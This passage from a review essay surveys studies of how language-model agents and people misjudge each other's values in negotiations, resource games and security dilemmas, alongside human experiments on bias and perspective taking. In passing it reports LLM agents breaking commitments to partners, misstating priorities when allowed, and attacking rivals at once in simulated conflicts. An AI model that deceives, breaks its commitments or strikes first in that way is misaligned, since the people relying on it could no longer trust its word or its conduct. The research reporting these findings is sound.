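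The agents that knew each other's goals had a false belief about what the other agent knew. In the sample prompt, each agent reads the other's goal but also reads that only it can see its own goal. A bargainer that knows the other side can see its target price has less reason to bluff, so correcting this belief might have changed the results.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to train agents to manage without the extra knowledge. They trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 conversations by the single writer, then had two copies play the scenarios, each knowing only its own goal. The average score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, but the agents had mostly learned to be agreeable. They made a sale in 93 per cent of the bargaining scenarios, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the style of the training conversations rather than better negotiating.

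Agents trained on conversations by a writer who could see both characters' lists of friends hardly improved at finding a mutual friend. The writer could have a character ask about the right person at once, and the shared name came up on average 13 per cent of the way into the conversation, compared with 39 per cent for agents who could not see both lists. The trained agents learned to ask about a friend early, but they did not know which friend to ask about. Conversations written with full knowledge are therefore poor training for agents that have to find out what others want.

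Readers often cannot tell which arrangement a published simulation used. Zhou and colleagues had to search the code of one well-known simulated town to find out, and they recommend that researchers always report what each agent could see.

### How well negotiators read each other

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, measured how much agents learn about each other's values from a negotiation. Two agents negotiated a job offer or a supply contract with five issues, and each had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. The tables below are made up, but every scenario had the same kinds of issue:

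| Issue | Points for the candidate | Points for the employer | What each side wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote work** | 35 | 12 | Opposite things, but the candidate cares more |
| **Bonus** | 12 | 35 | Opposite things, but the employer cares more |
| **Salary** | 25 | 25 | Opposite things, and both care equally |
| **Start date** | 20 | 18 | The same date |
| **Parking** | 8 | 10 | Neither cares much |

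If the two sides settle every issue halfway, each gets 50 points. They both do better if the candidate gets its way on remote work, the employer gets its way on the bonus and parking, and they split the difference on salary and choose the start date they both want. The candidate then gets 67.5 points and the employer 75.5. To find this deal, each side needs to know what the other cares about.

Each issue had five possible settlements, which makes 3,125 possible deals, so Li and colleagues could calculate exactly how good each agreement was. Of 160 negotiations, 154 ended in agreement, after about six turns on average. They compared these agreements with what a deal picked at random would achieve, if both sides would accept it:

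| | Negotiated deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint points lost, compared with the best deal** | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| **Deals that neither side could improve without hurting the other** | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| **Deals with the best outcome on the shared interest** | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The negotiators recovered a few joint points, but they did no better than chance on the issue where they wanted the same thing, missing the best outcome in 76.6 per cent of deals. The comparison with chance is slightly unfair to them, because picking at random among acceptable deals requires knowing which deals the other side would accept. Deception was not the main problem, since agents allowed to misstate their priorities lost 21.6 per cent of the joint points and agents told to be honest lost 19.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

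Agents with poor knowledge of each other's values therefore reached bad agreements much more often than they failed to agree. A deal that misses a shared interest still counts as conflict in the strict sense, because another deal would have been better for both sides, but neither side would notice the conflict.

Li and colleagues tested what an agent could infer by giving a model the transcript and one negotiator's private table, then asking it about the other negotiator. The model identified that negotiator's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess, but recognised the shared interest in only 36.9 per cent of cases. Its average confidence was almost the same when it was wrong about the top priority (0.52) as when it was right (0.54), so a designer could not use its confidence to catch misattributed values.

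The model's estimates of the partner's reservation value were off by 22.9 points on a scale of 100, and nearly always too high. We can tell they were too high because when the model also read that the partner was a senior negotiator, its estimate rose by 1.10 points and its error grew by almost the same amount, 1.09. In the earlier bargain over 100, a proposer who thinks the other side is tougher than it is offers too much but avoids a fight. If the negotiators made the same mistake, this may be one reason so few negotiations failed.

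### Projection in a language model

In another test, Li and colleagues had the model read the transcript as an outsider with its own stake in such deals. They gave it one of two private tables, one that matched the partner's priorities and one that reversed them, and kept everything else the same. The model identified the partner's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time with the matching table and 51.6 per cent of the time with the reversed one.

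The evidence about the partner was identical in both cases, so the difference of 15 percentage points must come from the reader's own stake, an effect called egocentric projection. It affects only part of the model's judgement, since the model still did much better than chance with the reversed table. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change it at all.

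Projection, or guessing that others are somewhat like you, is reasonable when you know nothing about them. But it would mislead the negotiators here, because the two sides never had the same top priority. It also makes tests unreliable, because if the agents happen to have similar values, accurate guesses based on projection will look like understanding.

The model also answered, on each negotiator's behalf, what the partner thought that negotiator's top priority was. These answers matched the negotiator's real top priority 68.8 per cent of the time, but the partner's own answers about that priority were right only 51.2 per cent of the time. The negotiators would therefore have overestimated how well their partners understood them, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky would call a misunderstanding.

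The answers about the partner's belief matched the partner's own answers 72.5 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they understand their partner's mind. However, a single model answered all these questions for both sides, so some of the matches may come from using the same model, and the answers may not reflect what the negotiators believed when they made their offers.

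The study does not establish how much the deals would have improved if agents had modelled their partners more accurately. In the half of negotiations with the more accurate models of the partner, agents got the best outcome on the shared interest in 26.7 per cent of deals, compared with 18.8 per cent in the other half. With about 77 deals in each half, this difference could easily be due to chance. No negotiator received the partner's true weights, and Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies how much each side reveals. They do not name the two model families that negotiated, which makes it hard to judge how current the results are.

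They propose two remedies for projection. A designer could make the agent's own stake less prominent, or have the agent write down what it thinks its partner wants before it sees its own table. Neither has been tested yet. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) describes software that would instead use Bayesian updating to estimate another agent's values from its actions, weighing ten possible values such as power and benevolence. But its list of actions includes "gathering resources greedily", a label that already implies a motive, and the second fisher at the lake misjudged a precaution by applying that kind of label to it.

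### When agents know what their partner needs

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave some agents part of a correct model of their partner. In their game, two agents buy from a shared stock of three materials, such as wood, stone and gold, to complete private projects that earn points. Each agent can send up to five messages before buying. If their orders for any material add up to more than the stock, both get nothing in that round. This conflict leaves both worse off than if they had ordered less.

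In one scenario, the stock holds 10 wood and 10 stone. The first agent can turn 5 wood and 1 stone into 9 points, and the second can turn 1 wood and 5 stone into 9 points. The stock is enough for either agent alone to do this twice. If both try to do it twice, together they order 12 wood and 12 stone and get nothing. If each does it once, each gets 9 points.

Yao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash play 720 four-round games. The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it saw both sides' projects. In pairs, the agents ordered too much in 15.7 per cent of rounds. They did so in 24.7 per cent of rounds when their goals conflicted most and in 6.9 per cent when they were fully compatible.

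Messages prevented many of these conflicts. When goals conflicted most, agents paired with copies of themselves ordered too much in about 78 per cent of rounds without messages and in about 30 per cent with them.

Yao and colleagues then told GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash from the start what the partner's projects were, and compared these games with the earlier ones:

| | Own projects known | Both sides' projects known |
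|---|---|---|
| **Rounds in which they ordered too much** | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| **Average share of the best joint score** | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| **Rounds with the best joint score** | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| **Rounds with mismatched beliefs** | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| **Rounds with a broken commitment** | 14.8% | 13.8% |

A separate language model judged which rounds had mismatched beliefs or broken commitments. Beliefs counted as mismatched if the agents acted on incompatible ideas about the rules, the stock or each other's needs, but not if they merely wanted the same scarce material.

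Supplying the projects almost eliminated mismatched beliefs but prevented only about a third of the costly conflicts, so most of the conflicts between these agents must have had another cause. One possible cause is that agents broke their promises. Across all 720 games, the judge found a broken commitment in 41.7 per cent of rounds with excessive orders, compared with 7.4 per cent of rounds with the best joint score.

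Some agents proposed a division, then worked out their order from scratch, ignoring their own proposal. Others switched to a project that was worth more to them after their partner had agreed to the plan. The partner sees only the final order, so it may mistake forgetfulness for bad faith. The study does not measure whether agents made this mistake.

The agents' failure to reach the best joint score more often is less serious than it looks. In the scenario above, the highest joint total is 19, which requires an uneven division such as 12 and 7. An even division of 9 each counts as a failure, although neither agent could gain from there without the other losing. Each agent was told to maximise its own reward, so it had no particular reason to give up points for a higher total.

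Knowing the partner's projects did make agents less flexible in other ways. When an earlier plan had worked but was not the best, they repeated it 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 23.1 per cent without this knowledge. Yao and colleagues suggest that the agents settled on a plan early and saw no need to renegotiate.

In the main comparison, agents were told what materials their partner's projects required. In a smaller version with 12 games, they were also told what the partner gained from those projects, which is closer to a full value model. They then reached the best joint score in 64.6 per cent of rounds (31 of 48). This is encouraging, but the sample is small and rounds in the same game are not independent.

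### Asking, guessing and repairing mistakes

Agents can also get this information from each other. In 20 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with strongly conflicting goals, Yao and colleagues told the agents to begin each round by sharing their projects. The share of rounds with excessive orders fell from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent, and the share with the best joint score rose from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent.

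When Yao and colleagues instead told the agents to think about which projects the partner might be pursuing, the share of rounds with the best joint score fell to 16.3 per cent. They say the instruction backfired, but the drop is only three or four rounds in 80. The results do suggest that asking a partner what it needs works better than trying harder to guess, at least when the partner has little reason to lie.

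After both agents had got nothing in a round, they scored points in 83.3 per cent of the following rounds. Each could see what the other had ordered, and the failure was obvious from the result. In Li and colleagues' study, negotiators who missed a shared interest had no such warning, because the deal still gave both of them something.

Yao and colleagues also had the judge identify rounds in which agents noticed and corrected a mismatch in their beliefs. It found such a repair in 23.8 per cent of all rounds, but this figure is unreliable because the judge agreed only weakly with a human reader about which rounds contained a repair.

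Being similar did not help agents coordinate. When goals conflicted most, mixed pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini ordered too much in 10.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 30.0 per cent when Sonnet played a copy of itself and 22.7 per cent when GPT-5 mini did. If agents mainly understood each other by projection, copies should have had the advantage. Yao and colleagues think different habits helped the mixed pairs, perhaps because copies tend to make the same demands.

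### Attacking an unknown rival

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) places language-model agents in a repeated version of the security dilemma. In each period, the agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game.

The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, with holding back while the rival attacks as the worst, so in a single period an agent does better by attacking, whatever its rival wants. Peace can be better if the game continues and payoffs add up, but the prompt did not specify whether they would. It also gave each agent only its own ranking, so each had to guess what its rival wanted.

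Four models played 20 games each in four versions. In the basic version, two agents did not know how long the game would last. The other versions added a third agent, told the agents that there were exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack. The figures for single models follow from the published averages:

| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
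|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| **All four** | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Adding a third agent made attacks more likely because each agent then had two rivals to worry about. When agents knew the game would end after the tenth period, they could reason backwards. In the tenth period there is no future to protect, so both should attack. Holding back in the ninth period then brings no later benefit, so they should attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Three quarters of the games with a known end finished with an attack in the first period.

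In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars also began in the first period, before the agents had seen any moves. Misreading the rival's behaviour therefore cannot have caused those 51 wars. The agents attacked either because of what they assumed about the rival or because of the payoffs alone.

When agents could send messages, the number of wars that began in the first period fell from 51 to 33. Only one later war occurred in either version. An agent could read its rival's message only after both had chosen, so the first-period drop must have come from knowing that messages were possible or from the changed wording of the prompt. After a peaceful first period, some agents used messages to build rules. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that either side should announce an attack one period in advance.

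The agents also wrote private reasons for each choice. Chupilkin sorted these by strategic logic, such as caution, trust or reasoning backwards from the end, and did not record which motives the agents attributed to their rivals. The reasons quoted for attacking mostly concern the payoffs. In a game with three agents, GPT-5 wrote that "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst". An agent could reason this way without believing that its rivals are greedy or hostile.

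In the basic game, 50.8 per cent of the written reasons favoured cooperation in the hope of a long game, and 27.9 per cent were about caution or striking first. These percentages mainly describe the peaceful models, because a peaceful game produced 20 written reasons and a game with an immediate attack produced only two. About 60 per cent of the reasons therefore came from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in this version.

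A useful follow-up would tell each agent that its rival prefers peace to a successful attack, then test whether GPT-5 still attacks in the first period. Chupilkin's suggestions for further work include games in which each side has private information about its resolve.

Agents may also fight because of the values they actually have. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 agents that had to share work and resources to survive, and used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values. When they removed benevolence from all the agents, the population soon collapsed. An agent in such a community would be correct to suspect that its neighbours don't care about it.

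### How far to trust these results

The reasons a language model writes down may not be what caused its choice. Chupilkin accepts this and treats them as generated text whose patterns are informative, not as a view into a mind. The prompt also asked for the action first, then the message and then the reasoning, so agents that followed this order wrote their reasons after they had chosen. Models such as GPT-5 can reason before they start their visible answer, but the study does not analyse that reasoning.

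The agents in Yao and colleagues' game wrote their private thoughts before their messages, so the thoughts could at least affect what followed. The main results of all these studies also rest on what the agents did rather than on what they wrote about their beliefs. For example, Li and colleagues' negotiators missed their shared interest in three out of four deals.

The models may also know some of the games from their training. Many textbooks cover the prisoner's dilemma and backward induction, the method of reasoning back from a known end, and Gemini named the method before applying it. Every game with a known end finished in an attack, but perhaps only because the models can repeat a famous argument, so this result may be little evidence of how they would act in an unfamiliar conflict. This objection is weaker for the other two games, for which Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues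 generated new scenarios with known best solutions that an agent could not have memorised.

Newer models may do better. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are very old for this field, so the 2024 scores are mainly of historical interest. Yao and colleagues used versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from autumn 2025 and GPT-5 mini from summer 2025, and did not test the strongest models available. A more capable model should infer a partner's needs more accurately, but it is less clear that it would keep its promises. The comparison with known projects suggests that keeping promises mattered more than inferring needs.

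All of these agents played invented roles, so the studies do not measure how often agents misjudge values when they work for real users. That would be harder to measure. Li and colleagues could score every guess because they had written the values themselves, whereas a company that deploys a negotiating agent usually has no list of what each user cares about and how much. The company and the users would see that the agents had reached an agreement, but as Li and colleagues point out, neither the transcript nor a satisfaction survey would show that both sides could have had a better deal.

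## Experiments with people

Players in game theory weigh evidence correctly even when their starting beliefs are wrong. Experiments test how well people do this. In a typical negotiation experiment, researchers give each participant a private table of points, as Li and colleagues did with language models. They can then check participants' beliefs about each other against these tables.

### Shared interests that negotiators miss

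Suppose a company wants to give its employees more training so that they can move between jobs, and the employees want more training because it makes their jobs more secure. But an employee who assumes that management wants less training may ask for only a little, and both sides get less than they wanted. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) uses a case like this to explain what the psychologist Leigh Thompson calls the *incompatibility bias*, the assumption that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own.

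In Thompson's simulated negotiation over eight issues, both sides wanted the same outcome on two. Bazerman reports that 39 per cent of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of these issues, so the failure rate per issue was between about 20 and 39 per cent. Even when pairs did agree on it, the negotiators often thought they had beaten the other side on that issue. The language-model negotiators described earlier missed their one shared interest in about three quarters of deals, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

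*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. The paper distinguishes two errors, both of which could occur in the earlier example of a job negotiation. A candidate who cares most about remote work makes a *fixed-sum error* by assuming that the employer does too. The candidate then sees nothing to trade, although the employer would gladly allow remote work in return for paying a smaller bonus. If both want the same start date, a candidate who assumes that the employer wants a different one makes an *incompatibility error*. The two errors appeared to be unrelated.

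Negotiators did most of their learning about each other in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie add that the important step was abandoning false beliefs early. But people who learn quickly may also bargain better for other reasons, so accuracy may not fully explain their higher earnings.

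*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and concluded that such agreements are pervasive. People sometimes accepted a worse outcome even when they realised that their interests were compatible. One possible reason is that negotiators may want to hide an interest they know they share. A job candidate can pretend to dislike the start date that both sides want, then "concede" it in return for a higher salary. If the employer tries the same trick, the two may agree on a date that suits neither.

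### Mistaking a situation for a motive

Pietroni (2008) traces the assumption of opposed interests to a lack of information. Negotiators often do not know the other side's priorities, so they assume the other side wants the same things they do and values them in the same way.

This egocentric projection explains the fixed-sum error well, because two sides with identical priorities have nothing to trade, but it does not explain the incompatibility error. Employees who projected their own wish for more training onto management would correctly conclude that management wants it too. To conclude the opposite, they must already think of the negotiation as a contest. If the two errors have different causes, it is less surprising that Thompson and Hastie found no connection between them.

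People also mistake the other side's circumstances for its character. A seller with three other buyers waiting has little reason to lower the price, but a buyer who doesn't know about them may decide that the seller is stubborn. According to *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts*, bargaining positions largely determine how people negotiate, but negotiators mainly attribute the other side's behaviour to personality traits such as agreeableness. They often know too little about the other side's situation to correct this impression.

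If the buyer bargains harder because the seller seems stubborn, the seller may become less accommodating, which the buyer then takes as further proof of stubbornness.

In *They saw a negotiation*, observers who favoured neither side were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests. Greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate but partisan ones less accurate, so telling partisans to pay closer attention is not enough.

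Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found in *Team negotiation* that when at least one side was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and earned more in total. Teams of friends judged less accurately than teams of people who were not friends, perhaps because friends are slower to question each other's assumptions.

### When thinking about the other side backfires

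Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, found that imagining a dispute from the other side's point of view, as advisers often tell negotiators to do, can make people behave more selfishly in competitive settings.

In *Be Mindwise*, Epley describes an experiment that closely resembles the lake. Four people represented fishing groups that shared a stock of cod. They knew how many fish the stock needed to survive, how many each group could catch, and what other fishing each group could do if the stock collapsed. After discussing the problem for 25 minutes, each person reported how much their group would catch the following year. Some of them first considered how much each of the others would think it fair to catch. These people trusted the others less and caught more, and their stocks collapsed the fastest.

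Another experiment involved a cookie-baking contest with a limited supply of good chocolate chips. The Program on Negotiation reports in *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* that participants who had thought about what would be fair for others named a smaller fair share for themselves than other participants did, but then took more chips.

People who consider their competitors' views expect selfish behaviour and respond by being more selfish themselves, a pattern Epley and colleagues call *reactive egoism*. The effect is weaker in cooperative settings. *The Dark Side of Empathy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a similar pattern in an imagined negotiation. Thinking about the other side's tactics made people more willing to use unethical tactics against a competitor, but not against someone they had cooperated with.

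Thinking about their opponents had not made people more accurate, so these results need not conflict with Thompson and Hastie's finding that accurate negotiators do better. In the 2006 negotiations, the people who thought about their partners overestimated how selfish they would be more than the control group did. They were reacting to a worse value model, built from stereotypes about competitors. The fishing groups may have been willing to limit their catch if the others did, as in a stag hunt, until thinking about the others convinced them that this was too risky.

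Considering others can also cause resentment when the belief behind the resentment is correct. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) argue that when people who think they have done more than their share of the work consider their colleagues, they may notice how little those colleagues contributed. This may make the division of labor seem more unfair than before.

### Asking works better than imagining

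*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether imagining another person's perspective helps people judge that person more accurately. In 25 experiments, participants judged emotions from faces, tried to spot lies and predicted their partners' preferences, among other tasks. About two thirds of people in a separate survey expected perspective taking to help. In the experiments, it did not consistently improve accuracy, which fell slightly overall. Perspective taking reduced egocentric bias, but participants replaced their own views with guesses that were no more accurate.

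This can even make predictions less accurate, because projection helps when two people are alike. Eyal and colleagues cite an older experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them.

Epley describes an experiment with 104 couples in which one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 questions about attitudes. Without special instructions, the predictions correlated at 0.5 with the real answers and were off by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When people first wrote about a typical day in their partner's life and tried to imagine being them, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the average error rose to 1.7. When people could first discuss the questions with their partner, the average error was slightly more than half that of the group without special instructions.

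Asking more than doubled the number of answers people got right, but those who asked thought they had done only slightly better than those who imagined. If people cannot tell how much asking helps, they may not bother to ask.

Epley also retells a story from a military officer in Afghanistan. American forces had given civilians a telephone number for reporting Taliban fighters, but few called. The officers thought the civilians did not know the number or did not want to report anyone. When the officers asked, they learned that people had tried to call, but the Taliban shut down the phone towers before entering a town.

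Spouses in an experiment have little reason to lie about whether they pay in cash, whereas a negotiator may gain by hiding what matters most to them. Eyal and colleagues also cite negotiations in which perspective taking improved the result for both sides, and suggest that it may have made people more willing to cooperate rather than given them more insight into the other side.

### What knowing an opponent's preferences is worth

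Most of these experiments compare people who happened to judge others' values accurately with people who did not. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018) instead showed participants what their opponents wanted. The participants divided "cakes", which stand for anything whose parts people value differently, such as land.

In the simplest procedure, one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose Anna and Ben divide a 100-metre strip of land that is worth 120 points to each of them. For Anna, that value is spread evenly over the first 60 metres, and for Ben, over the whole strip. If Anna knows nothing about Ben, she can cut at 30 metres, which gives her 60 points whichever piece he takes. He takes the longer piece, worth 84 points to him. If she knows his preferences, she can cut just short of 50 metres. Ben still takes the longer piece, but it is worth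 barely more than 60 points to him, and Anna gets almost 100.

In the experiment, about 130 people divided eight cakes with between one and three computer players that always acted on their true preferences. Each cake had its own procedure and came up seven times with the same opponents. Participants had to manage without knowing the opponents' preferences for five rounds and then saw them for the last two:

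| Procedure (number of players) | Average points without knowledge | Average points with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **I cut, you choose (2)** | 77 | 87 |
| **Cut middle (2)** | 84 | 88 |
| **Last challenger (3)** | 40 | 46 |
| **Super fair (3)** | 44 | 49 |
| **Last challenger (4)** | 41 | 43 |
| **Leftmost leaves (4)** | 23 | 25 |
| **Super fast (4)** | 27 | 28 |
| **Leftmost leaves (3)** | 48 | 45 |

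Only the gains in the first four rows are statistically significant. In two procedures, participants would have done better to ignore what they knew and cut honestly. Honest cuts would have given them 90 points in "cut middle" and at least 30 in "leftmost leaves" with four players. Kyropoulou and colleagues attribute this to participants reusing tricks that had worked before, such as cutting a little further to the right, in procedures where they should have cut further to the left.

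The table probably overstates the value of being told the preferences, because participants saw them only after five rounds of practice. In "I cut, you choose", their average rose from 68 points in the first round to 82 in the fifth and 89 in the seventh. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, earnings rose significantly in only two of the eight procedures. People had therefore already learned much of what they needed by trying different cuts.

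They did not learn efficiently, though. If Anna cuts at 40 metres and Ben takes the right-hand piece, she should realise that cutting at 35 metres next time can only shrink her own piece. In the simplest procedure, 101 of 133 people made at least one cut that earlier rounds had shown to be a bad idea.

The computer players could not hide their preferences, refuse a division or retaliate. The experiment therefore measures how much one side gains from knowing the others' preferences, but cannot show whether that knowledge prevents fights. In the example with Anna and Ben, Anna gains partly by leaving Ben worse off. The experiment's closest measure of conflict is envy, which here means preferring somebody else's piece to one's own. Envy became less common in seven of the eight procedures once people knew the others' preferences, but in "leftmost leaves" with three players it rose from 62 to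 71 per cent of rounds.

### Seeing what the other player meant to do

In the models of misperception, conflict starts because a player cannot tell a hostile choice from an accident. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, had participants play repeated games in which the move carried out was sometimes not the one the player had chosen. In some games, they removed the uncertainty by showing players what their partner had chosen as well as what had happened.

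If nine in ten partners choose to cooperate and each move has a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, a player sees a hostile result in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of cases. Half of these results are accidents, so a player who retaliates after every hostile result will punish a partner who chose to cooperate in half of those cases.

Players cooperated more when they could see each other's intentions, and about as much as in games without errors. This agrees with the theory that hidden intentions turn accidents into feuds. Most players who could see intentions used simpler strategies and responded only to the move their partner had intended. But when cooperation paid well, some forgave a partner who had tried to defect and cooperated by mistake, and when it paid less, some punished accidental defections.

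Seeing a partner's intention doesn't reveal its values, since even a selfish player may cooperate for fear of retaliation. The experiment tests what happens when misperception disappears but mistrust remains.

Outside a laboratory, people usually have to say what they meant, and they may lie. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied a game in which errors could change players' moves, and let players announce the move they had intended. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when cooperation was very rewarding, but reduced it when the rewards were lower. Arechar and colleagues conclude that such talk promotes cooperation only where people already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

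### Arms races with nothing to win

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) designed a game in which attacking brings no direct gain. Two players separately earn between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars in each of 12 rounds. In each round, a player can buy one "rocket" for 1 dollar and can strike the other player for 1.50. A strike by the player with more rockets ruins the other, who loses everything earned so far, receives only 10 per cent of later earnings and cannot strike back. If both have the same number, a strike ruins both.

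Players who care only about money, and know this about each other, should never arm or attack, but people do not always trust each other to behave this way. Abbink and colleagues report that in an earlier version without rockets, fear led up to 80 per cent of participants to strike, although some pairs built enough trust to stay at peace.

Fear of what the other player will do later can make a strike look sensible. Suppose a player is one rocket ahead with six rounds left and expects the other to buy a rocket every round. Keeping the lead would cost 6 dollars, while a strike costs 1.50. If the other player would have stopped buying, the strike wastes money and ruins someone who was no threat.

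Abbink and colleagues compared the basic game with three variations:

- When players could not see how many rockets the other had, they attacked much less often but did not buy significantly fewer rockets.
- When one player started with an extra half-rocket, so that the two could never be equal, attacks became far more common.
- When the players had to bargain with each other to earn money, they attacked less often but did not necessarily arm less.

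The first result is consistent with Baliga and Sjöström's argument that secrecy about weapons can prevent attacks. Players in this version could not deter anyone by displaying their rockets, so they probably bought them as insurance. We cannot tell from a strike whether the striker was afraid or spiteful, so the attack rates alone do not measure how often players misjudged each other's values.

None of these variations tests whether talking reduces arming. Arechar and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that it would, since both players in this game already do better in peace. But their players were trying to prevent misunderstandings over single moves, whereas a promise not to buy rockets covers many rounds.

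### How opposed groups explain each other

In a 1990 study, the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked Americans to judge a proposal for reducing nuclear arms. Bazerman reports that 56 per cent of those who thought it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. Only 27 per cent of those who thought it came from President Reagan said it favoured the Soviet Union.

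Some of this suspicion may have been reasonable. People who know little about missiles can take an offer from Gorbachev as evidence that it suits the Soviet Union. But unless the two countries' interests are opposed, that is not evidence that the proposal harms the United States. Bazerman quotes a congressman who assumed that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's interest. By that logic no treaty could be acceptable to both countries, even though a war would have been a disaster for both.

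Groups in conflict also disagree about why each side fights. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, studied 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. People explained their own group's aggression more by love of their group than by hatred of the other, and the other group's aggression more by hatred than by love.

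If Israelis attribute an Israeli attack mainly to love of Israel and Palestinians attribute it mainly to hatred of Palestinians, at least one side is wrong. We should not assume that a group's account of its own motives is accurate, because it may be flattering. So we can't tell from the disagreement alone how much of the error lies on each side.

People who showed this bias were less willing to negotiate or vote for a compromise. This makes sense if they believed the other side was fighting out of hatred, since such a group may refuse a deal that would satisfy one fighting to keep its members safe.

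Waytz and colleagues also offered people money for judging the other group accurately. This reduced both the bias and its consequences. The payment gave people no new facts, so they may already have known more about their opponents than they normally used. Some may have just given the answer they thought would earn the money, but that would not easily explain why they also became less hostile to compromise.

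### Correcting false beliefs about opponents

Other experimenters tell people what the other side actually thinks, then measure whether this changes their own attitudes. These studies are the closest human parallel to a designer giving an agent an accurate model of another agent's values.

Lees and Cikara (2020), in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, corrected people's beliefs about what another group believes. In seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 participants in total, people overestimated how negatively the other group viewed the actions of the participants' own group, but only in competitive settings, not in cooperative ones. In American politics, the people who were most mistaken were more likely to think that the other party was obstructing them on purpose. Telling people that they were mistaken made them attribute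 fewer bad motives to the other party, especially if their error had been large. Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries and found broadly similar results.

In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for violence, and its willingness to take part in it, by 245 to 442 per cent. If the true level were 10 on a scale of 100, they would have guessed between about 35 and 54. A short correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34 per cent in one experiment and their willingness to engage in it by 44 per cent in another. Support for violence was still significantly lower about a month later.

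These percentages are changes relative to the uncorrected group. Because actual support for violence was already low, even a large relative reduction is a small change on the scale. But the stag hunt does predict a reduction, because someone who favours violence only as a defence against violent opponents has less reason to favour it after learning that most opponents are peaceful.

Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*. When partisans learned that their opponents were more committed to democratic rules than they had thought, they became more committed to those rules themselves and less willing to vote for candidates of their own party who broke them.

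The best test of how corrections compare with other methods is a 2024 study of 32,059 Americans led by Jan Voelkel, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. Stories about likeable people from the other party and reminders of a shared identity reduced partisan dislike the most. Correcting false beliefs about the other party's views was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. So a correction may stop people from wanting to break the rules in self-defence, even if other methods do more to make them like their opponents.

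More recent work suggests that reductions in dislike do not last. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why depolarization is hard*, combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments reduced dislike by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. Giving people several treatments at once or repeating them over time did not help much. The month-long effect that Mernyk and colleagues found may still be real, because many of the 77 treatments were not corrections, and Mernyk and colleagues measured support for violence instead of dislike.

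The evidence about behaviour is much weaker. The experimenters used survey questions to measure support for violence and willingness to vote for a candidate, and did not observe any violence or real votes. Real politics would also keep giving people reasons to doubt the correction.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Some of these errors come from missing information that an artificial agent would also lack. An agent that sees a seller refuse every offer, but doesn't know about the other buyers, can easily conclude that the seller is stubborn. Its designer could let it ask about the seller's circumstances as well as what the seller wants. The experiment with couples suggests that asking would help more than telling the agent to think harder, although a seller might lie about having other buyers.

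Other errors may depend on human loyalties. An agent may not have a group whose motives it wants to see favourably, so it might not explain conflicts as Waytz and colleagues' participants did. But a language model could still have such habits, because it learned from what people wrote and because, as Li and colleagues found, its own stake can distort its judgement.

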